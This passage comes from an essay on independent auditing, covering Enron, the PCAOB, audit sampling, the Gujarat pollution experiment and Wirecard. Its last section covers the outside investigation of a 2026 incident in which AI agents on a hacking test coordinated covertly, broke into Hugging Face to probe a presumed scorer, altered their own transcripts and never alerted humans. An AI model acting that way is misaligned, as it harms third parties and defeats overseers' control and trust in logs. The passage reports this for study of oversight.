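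The SEC also found that Musica or the company's comptroller had appointed the auditors each year by letter, and that most directors had no part in the appointment and did not know its terms. The SEC recommended, but did not require, that shareholders elect the auditor and that a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate the candidates and arrange the audit.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

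An auditor who objects to a client's accounts risks losing the client. The usual defence of the system is that a large audit firm has thousands of clients and would be foolish to ruin its reputation for one of them. This is a good argument about the firm as a whole, but it is weaker for the partner in charge of a single large account, whose career may depend on keeping that client.

Enron, a Houston energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so its auditors had to assess work done by their own colleagues.

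In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to consider whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), they decided they could manage the risks and estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections.

It is hard to prove that money caused Andersen's failures. In July 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) was still asking whether Andersen's extensive consulting had compromised its independence. Even without the consulting, Andersen would have risked losing $25 million a year in audit fees.

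On October 12, 2001, an Andersen lawyer emailed staff a reminder of the firm's policy on discarding documents. Five days later the SEC asked Enron for information, and on October 19 Enron told Andersen, its auditor, about the inquiry. On October 23 David Duncan, the partner in charge, told his team to follow the document policy. They shredded papers and deleted emails until the SEC subpoenaed Andersen on November 8. Democracy Now!'s *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power* reports that Andersen admitted destroying thousands of documents and messages.

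Morrison (2004), a retired accountant who once worked at Andersen, argues that before any subpoena existed, its staff destroyed only things like duplicates of old memos, old magazines and charity appeals. That may be true of much of the material, but outsiders can no longer check. An airline in the same position would already have had a duty to preserve its records.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. A jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up its licences to audit. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had collapsed and 28,000 people had lost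 their jobs. Its collapse left companies with four giant audit firms to choose from instead of five, which gave the government a strong reason not to destroy another.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, revealed a multibillion-dollar fraud. The Act took the hiring of auditors away from managers. An audit committee, made up of directors with no other financial ties to the company, must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor.

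The SEC had proposed something similar in 1940. The New York Stock Exchange had required audit committees since 1978, and Enron had one, chaired by a former accounting professor. The Act gave these committees more power, but their members still sit on the company's board and get most of their information from its managers. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the watchdog group POGO, argues that the government should simply "stop calling dependent auditors independent".

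The Act also bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and internal auditing. Most of these services would leave auditors checking their own firm's work. Auditors can still sell tax advice if the company's audit committee approves.

The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over after five years, which makes it harder for a partner to build a career around one client, but the firm can stay indefinitely. European Union rules go further and generally require large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow longer. Changing firms brings in auditors with no past mistakes to defend, but they need time to learn the business and may miss more at first.

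Under a cooling-off rule, an audit firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The restriction is modest and would not have affected Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had moved from Andersen to Enron about ten years before the scandal.

Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation can now go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not started. This closes much of the gap that Andersen's defenders relied on. Prosecutors have to prove intent, so the law does not stop a company from routinely deleting records for unrelated reasons. Auditors have a stricter duty to keep their working papers (the records of what they checked, how, and what they found) for seven years.

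### An inspector for the auditors

Before 2002 the large American audit firms reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review that became public in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the firms that audit public companies, and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

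A levy on public companies and brokers pays for the PCAOB, so the companies fund the inspector without choosing it. A Tech Policy Press article proposed a similar arrangement for AI, with developers paying into a common fund for outside assessors.

The SEC appoints the board's five members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated*. Congress had protected the members from dismissal without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, long before NTSB members lost theirs. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021. His successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign.

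By then Republicans had tried to abolish the board. In spring 2025 a House committee voted 30 to 22, along party lines, to move the board's work into the SEC (CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025)). The full House narrowly passed the plan as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Dan Gallagher, a Republican former SEC commissioner, argued that the SEC could do the work "with a lot less process" and at lower cost, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled*. Many accounting firms thought the board had gone too far under Williams, but they took no official position on abolishing it.

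*The Coming SEC-PCAOB Merger?*, the law firm Cooley's summary of the case against abolishing the PCAOB, says that experienced inspectors would be unlikely to accept lower government pay. It also notes that a 2022 agreement lets PCAOB employees inspect audit firms in China but does not cover US government staff. The China problem is harder because the SEC could not solve it by spending more money.

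The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and it was not in the final law. The PCAOB therefore survived on procedural grounds rather than on its merits. *The Economic Risks of Dismantling the PCAOB* (Kim, 2026) describes proposals to dismantle it as still under discussion in spring 2026.

Meanwhile the PCAOB has become smaller. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget for it of about $362 million, about 9 percent less than the previous year's. In August the PCAOB was restructuring several offices and planned to close the one that represented investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). It had also postponed a standard on audit firms' quality control by a year, to December 15, 2026.

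But the board still enforces its rules. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the board set up five specialist enforcement units in November. It is too early to tell whether the units will bring more or stronger cases.

### The five questions applied to auditors and their inspector

| Question | Financial auditor | PCAOB |
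| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the examiner? | The audit committee of the company's board | The SEC |
| Who pays? | The company | Public companies and brokers, through a levy |
| Who sets the scope? | Auditing standards set a minimum that the company cannot reduce | The PCAOB, under the SEC's supervision |
| What access is guaranteed? | Whatever the auditor needs before it will sign | The audit firm's working papers |
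| Who controls publication? | The auditor writes the opinion and the company must file it | The PCAOB, though the law keeps some criticisms of audit firms confidential |

A public company has to file audited accounts every year, and an auditor who cannot see enough evidence can refuse to give the opinion the company needs. This gives auditors access even though they cannot issue subpoenas. It is a crime for the company's officers to mislead or pressure the auditor.

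A company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the departing auditor over the accounts. It must also ask that auditor for a letter stating whether the disclosure is correct, and file the letter with the SEC, where investors can read it.

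## How an audit works and whether paid auditors tell the truth

A large company makes millions of sales and payments a year, and its auditor can check only a small share of them. The auditor therefore has to decide which records to check, what to compare them with, and how large an error to tolerate.

### Planning the audit

A company's accounts are a set of claims by its managers. Suppose a furniture wholesaler reports that customers owe it $40 million at the end of the year. Its managers are claiming that the debts exist, that the customers will probably pay, and that each sale belongs to that year rather than the next. Auditors test these claims separately because each can be false while the others are true.

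To look for invented customer debts, an auditor picks entries from the company's ledger and looks for outside evidence of each sale, such as a delivery receipt signed by the customer. This test can't reveal bills that the company owes but has left out of the ledger. To find those, the auditor has to start elsewhere, such as with payments the company made in January, and check whether it had recorded the debts in December.

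Auditors then judge where a serious error or fraud is most likely. A standard model multiplies three chances:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. If the auditor will accept an overall risk of 5 percent, and puts inherent risk at 80 percent and control risk at 50 percent, detection risk can be at most 12.5 percent. If the company's checks catch nothing, the limit falls to 6.25 percent and the auditor has to test more. These percentages are guesses, but the model helps auditors direct their effort to the right places, which the McKesson & Robbins auditors failed to do.

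An error is material if it could change a reasonable investor's decision. Auditors often start from 5 percent of pre-tax profit, so if the wholesaler earned $20 million, the threshold would be $1 million. They usually use a lower figure in their checks, because small errors can add up. An error below the threshold can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a bribe. Auditors of listed companies in Britain have to publish their threshold, but American auditors don't have to.

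Next, the auditor tests the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors. For instance, a company may forbid anyone who approves a payment from also recording it. The auditor can pick some payments and check that two people handled each one. If the controls work, the auditor can test fewer of the company's figures. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors of larger American public companies have also had to give an opinion on these controls. But controls are a weak defence against a chief executive, who can order staff to ignore them.

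### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction *p* of a company's payment records is faulty, and the auditor picks *n* records at random. Each record picked has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5 percent of a company's records are faulty, the chance that 59 records picked at random are all clean is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent. With 58 records the chance is 5.1 percent, so 59 is the smallest sample that brings it below 5 percent. An auditor who finds 59 clean records can therefore claim 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of all the records are faulty, meaning that if the true rate were 5 percent or more, a sample this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the true rate is below 5 percent also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand, so it may not be 95 percent.

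The same 59 records are enough whether the company has ten thousand or ten million. But a stricter limit requires a larger sample. The auditor needs 299 clean records to show that fewer than 1 percent are faulty, and 2,995 to show that fewer than 0.1 percent are. If one of the 59 is faulty, the auditor can no longer make the original claim. A sample that allows for one fault needs 93 records.

Random sampling works well for finding common faults but will probably miss a single very large one. If one record in 10,000 is false, a sample of 59 has only a 0.6 percent chance of including it. When testing amounts of money, auditors therefore often give every dollar, rather than every record, the same chance of selection. This makes a $2 million debt a thousand times as likely to be selected as a $2,000 one. Auditors may also check every very large item.

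The calculation assumes random selection. If managers choose the records, or learn in advance which ones the auditor will want, they can tidy those up. The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a faulty record, since a good forgery will be counted as clean however large the sample is.

### Outside evidence and the opinion

The main defence against forgery is evidence from someone outside the company. An auditor checking whether the wholesaler has $10 million in the bank writes to the bank and asks it to reply directly. The auditor should find the bank's address independently and keep control of the correspondence, or the company can supply a false address and answer the letter itself. Customers asked to confirm what they owe often don't reply, in which case the auditor can check whether they later paid. An outsider can also lie for the company, as the sham suppliers did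 for McKesson & Robbins.

The auditor records all this in working papers, which should be detailed enough for an experienced auditor not involved in the audit to see why the team reached its conclusion. For American public companies, a second partner reviews the work before the firm signs the opinion.

In a clean, or unqualified, opinion, the auditor states that the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a particular problem. If the problems are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who could not get enough evidence to judge gives a disclaimer of opinion. This can damage the company as much as an adverse opinion, because the SEC generally refuses accounts without a clean opinion.

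A clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which means high confidence but not a guarantee (some proposals for AI audits also grade assurance by level). A clean opinion doesn't mean that the company is well run or a good investment.

### The right to see the books

British auditors have a legal right to evidence as well as the power to refuse an opinion. Under section 499 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor may see the company's books "at all times" and demand explanations from its directors and employees, anyone who holds its records, and its British subsidiaries and their auditors. People who have left those positions must also answer questions about their time in them. Prosecutors cannot use a person's answers against them, except in a case about misleading the auditor. The auditor cannot demand legally privileged material.

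Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor materially false information can go to prison for up to two years, according to *Auditor's rights to information*, the Act's section on offences. An auditor who cannot get the necessary information must say so in the report, according to the government's explanatory notes on *Sections 498 to 502*.

These powers are weaker than they look. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion article from the accountants' institute ICAEW, suggests that they are not being successfully enforced. Section 499 also does little to help an auditor obtain records from an unrelated bank, whereas the NTSB could subpoena such records if they were relevant to an accident.

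The American rules focus on interference with the auditor. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) bars a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor. It can cover a customer who sends a false confirmation at an officer's request, or an officer who threatens to cancel the audit or tries to have a partner taken off it because the auditor objects to the accounts. The attempt does not have to succeed, and the rule applies if the person knew or should have known that it could make the accounts materially misleading.

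Some commenters on the draft rule feared that customers and suppliers would become reluctant to talk to auditors. The SEC replied that it would not punish honest and reasonable mistakes. Proving why a company changed its auditor is a harder problem, because the rule still allows changes for legitimate reasons and a company can usually find such a reason.

### Who can sue the auditor

The threat of a lawsuit should make auditors more careful, but investors often have trouble suing them. In Britain, under the Companies Act 2006, the auditor addresses its report to the company's members. The House of Lords held in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) that an auditor owes its duty to the company and its shareholders as a group, so someone who loses money by relying on the audit to buy shares normally has no claim.

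In the United States, people who buy shares in a registered public offering can sue the auditor over false accounts in the offering documents, and the auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably. People who buy existing shares on the stock market generally have to show that the auditor meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless.

Judges have limited investors' claims against auditors partly because an auditor cannot know how many people will rely on its opinion, or for how much money. One bad audit could otherwise bankrupt a firm with thousands of honest employees. This worry is reasonable, but the limits leave investors who rely on an audit with much less power over the auditor than the company that pays for it has.

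### The Gujarat experiment

Outsiders seldom learn the correct figures in a financial audit, so it is hard to tell how much the client's payment affects the auditor. Pollution is easier to check because a second inspector can go back to the same chimney. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that used such repeat checks, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

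Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting factories there to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. Under the scheme's safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify those who filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

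The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the others to hire auditors as before. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
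- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old system. Their readings differed most obviously from the auditors' for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the plants had reported that only 7 percent of readings exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had put 73 percent of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, a range that attracts less suspicion than very low readings would, but the engineers found only 19 percent there.

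Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. This was not simply because it attracted more honest firms, since audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mostly in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

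Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator imposed penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it issued a closure notice or disconnected utilities more than 70 percent of the time. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Honest audits therefore worried the worst polluters most, and the audits would probably have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

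Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if a plant could still bribe its auditor, and a higher fee without re-checking might have raised the auditor's income without making the reports more accurate.

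The new system also did not lead more plants to submit to an audit. About three in ten filed no report in a given year under either system, and some of the worst polluters may have been among them. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

Applying these results to other kinds of audit requires some care. A financial auditor needs months to learn a big company's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Large accounting firms also have more valuable reputations than small pollution auditors in Gujarat. But the experiment is good evidence that the same auditors can behave very differently depending on who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. American financial auditing has adopted checks on auditors' work, but not the changes to who chooses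 and pays them.

### What the PCAOB's inspections measure

PCAOB inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and examine the work behind them. The most widely used result is the share with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence for it. The latest figures, reported by Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, are much better than those of earlier years:

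| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The years given are the years of the inspections. The PCAOB reports a rate of 39 percent for all the firms inspected in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with a rate of 66 percent in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

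These percentages do not measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose riskier ones. A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. The auditor may have checked too little, but the accounts happened to be correct. Conversely, an inspector who reads thorough working papers may not notice that a bank statement in them is forged. PCAOB inspectors mainly judge whether the auditor's evidence was good enough, whereas the engineers in Gujarat took new measurements.

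The firms have their own reasons to be cautious about the figures. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, stresses in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not a full assessment of a firm. It also takes the falling rates as a sign of real progress. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, casts more doubt on the results. It calculates that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement between 2024 and 2025 about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent instead of 8. The article points out that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection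 report and can ask the board to change it, and the law keeps those exchanges secret.

This explanation is speculative, as the article's author admits. The calculation rules out luck but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Rates have also swung widely before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives Big Four rates of 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022. The firms may well have improved, but the PCAOB's enforcement has also weakened, with penalties falling by half in 2025 to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Publishing the draft findings would help settle the question, but the law does not allow it.

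### Wirecard

Wirecard, a card-payment processor, was one of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. In June 2020 it admitted that about €1.9 billion, supposedly in trust accounts abroad, was "highly unlikely" to exist, and it filed for insolvency a few days later (Degen, 2026). The missing money was about a quarter of its reported assets, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. EY had given the company clean audit opinions for about a decade.

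Wirecard said that partner companies in Asia handled payments for it and that a trustee kept its share of the earnings in banks, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. Auditors usually check such a claim by writing to the bank. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the Singapore bank directly. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate international fraud and had received false confirmations for the 2019 accounts, which it refused to sign. Both versions may be true, but the fraud would have been much harder to sustain if EY had insisted earlier on hearing from the bank.

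EY also had warnings from the Financial Times, which had been publishing allegations about Wirecard's accounts for years, although the German financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. In late 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the money. Wirecard was paying KPMG too, so being paid by the client cannot fully explain EY's failure. KPMG had a narrower question and no earlier opinions on Wirecard to defend.

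Around 50,000 shareholders sought damages from Wirecard's estate. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that they rank behind ordinary creditors. Claims on the estate total about €15.4 billion, so the shareholders are unlikely to get anything from it. EY, Wirecard's auditor, is a more promising target because it has money, but the investors have made little progress against it. In February 2025 a Bavarian court refused to decide EY's liability to thousands of them in a single test case, according to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025).

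The Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision in October 2026. Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) treats the ruling as a defeat for the investors, but their lawyers welcomed it because they can now resume the paused individual lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). More than six years after the collapse, the courts had not decided whether EY must compensate the investors.

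Outsiders also struggled to find out what EY had done. In November 2020, current and former EY partners declined to fully answer a parliamentary committee's questions, citing professional confidentiality. The Federal Court of Justice later ruled that two of the auditors had to testify, but cancelled their fines because the law had been unclear, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported.

Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who is seeking €1.5 billion from EY, had to sue to see EY's files on the company. The court largely ruled in the administrator's favour, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*. The law firm SZA dates the ruling to December 11, 2025, and says it gives audited companies in general a right to inspect their auditor's files. The ruling does not give that right to the shareholders who relied on the audit.

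## The first outside investigation of a serious AI incident

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. This was the first outside investigation of a serious AI incident. The investigators did not have to sue for access, as Wirecard's administrator did to see the auditor's files, but OpenAI decided most of the investigation's terms.

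### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code called a flag. About 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible, which the test's developers did not intend. According to METR, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7 and meant to isolate them from each other. About 95 percent of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off that model's usual blocks on hacking for the test.

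On July 8, agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages in a store of software packages they all used. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended flaws, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. Their attempts to get around this check led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

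On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

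### How it came to light

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

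OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and another team found related activity on June 27. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It replaced the package store with a fresh one on July 6 and approved a restart on July 7, but a day later agents were leaving each other messages again.

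Replacing a compromised system is sensible, but the replacement erased every message the agents had left in the old one. To preserve evidence, airlines must photograph or sketch wreckage before moving it, if they can. OpenAI gave the investigators only one transcript from before the replacement and assured them that they were not missing any critical steps.

Agents could have edited or deleted the later messages before OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, because by July 19 they had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks such tampering is unlikely, since it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message, but it could not rule it out because it had no transcripts from that final week.

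### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI reached an agreement on July 29 with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. The agreement allowed them to investigate events from June 26 to July 13 and answer seven questions. Six covered the models involved, the agents' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.

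The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how the company planned to fix them. An accident board would need to answer most of these before it could determine a probable cause. METR and Redwood could establish what the agents did and some of their reasons for doing it, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them.

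The investigators were originally going to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and had about 285 by their second visit. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

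OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When the investigators repeated their check on this larger set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. The check, which is much like the way auditors test ledgers, gave the investigators good reason to trust the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, although OpenAI had assembled it.

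The extra data changed the results. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as saying the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during the last visit. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully altered some of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after two days, as planned, the published report would have lacked this finding, one of its most important.

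### What the investigators found

Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have stopped these agents, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Ethical objections occasionally stopped an action, as when one agent vetoed another's plan to email a real person and the other agent dropped it. But the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted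 one.

Agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the examined transcripts. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer rather than human readers. METR found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries in its transcript. But a skilful alteration would be harder to spot, so the true share may be higher. A pilot can stop or erase an aircraft's recorder but can't make it record a different flight. Investigators of AI incidents can't assume in the same way that a transcript is accurate.

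### The limits they describe

Three people had six days to analyze more than a thousand transcripts, each often millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford.

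Sol made serious mistakes. It left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking label, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis.

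Some findings are therefore more reliable than others. A plain text search identified the agents that had used the message board, and it is hard to see how Sol could have distorted that result. But Sol decided which agents had attacked Hugging Face and which had altered their transcripts, and the investigators know it missed some that had altered theirs. Its summaries of the agents' motives deserve the most caution. METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI. That is surely true, but more time and more people would have made it less dependent on Sol.

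The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. Unlike a financial auditor, METR had no fees to lose, but it relies on good relationships with AI developers for access. The investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

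OpenAI gave METR four rounds of comments before the report was published on August 26. These led to changes in emphasis and tone as well as corrections. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw chains of thought, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the investigation, and it states at the top of its report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. One noted redaction covered how the research model was trained and used, which might help explain its behaviour.

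### Were the terms too narrow?

The investigators called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Although it was not required to, OpenAI had given them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them question nine of its researchers while its own inquiry was still under way, and supplied more data when they showed that the first batches were inadequate.

Most critics objected to the arrangement rather than to the investigators. Arnold and Llerena complained that outsiders could investigate only with OpenAI's consent. This was true of METR, Redwood and CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI brought in to validate key findings in OpenAI's own technical report. Hugging Face, however, could examine its own systems without asking OpenAI, and its published timeline supported METR's account of when the attack ended. Victims of AI incidents will not always have such useful records. If the agents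 had damaged only OpenAI's systems, OpenAI would have held nearly all the evidence.

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers, but object that the company chose the investigators and what the investigators could see. They also criticise the short visits, the late arrival of the fuller data, the restricted dates and the lack of access to the research model. These criticisms are all factually correct, though some need qualifying.

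The delay in getting data was partly METR's choice. On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a list of the broader data it wanted, but said it would go ahead without it if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that a complete set would take much longer to assemble. OpenAI produced most of the missing transcripts after the tracing exercise showed how much the investigators lacked.

The end date, July 13, is reasonable because Hugging Face cut off the agents that day. The start date, June 26, is harder to defend. OpenAI said it chose that date because it was when a model first gained administrator access to the package store, but the investigators could not check whether this was the first time. The dates also excluded the warnings in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13.

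The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model away after it had hacked another company was prudent, but it prevented outsiders from rerunning the test with tasks that could be completed, or without the message board, to see whether the agents would behave differently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved.

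OpenAI cited intellectual property for many of its redactions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, points out that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about their secrets. "I think that it can be done for A.I. providers," she said. American aviation law supports her argument, since NTSB investigators can see a manufacturer's trade secrets. OpenAI's concerns could justify leaving some details out of a public report, but they are a poor reason to withhold those details from investigators.

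Cotra drew a similar conclusion from her own investigation. Jackson and Ford quote her view that the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering to share data or bring in outsiders. The investigation set a good precedent for how much a developer can share, but not for independence, because OpenAI kept too much control over it.

### The five questions applied to OpenAI and the NTSB

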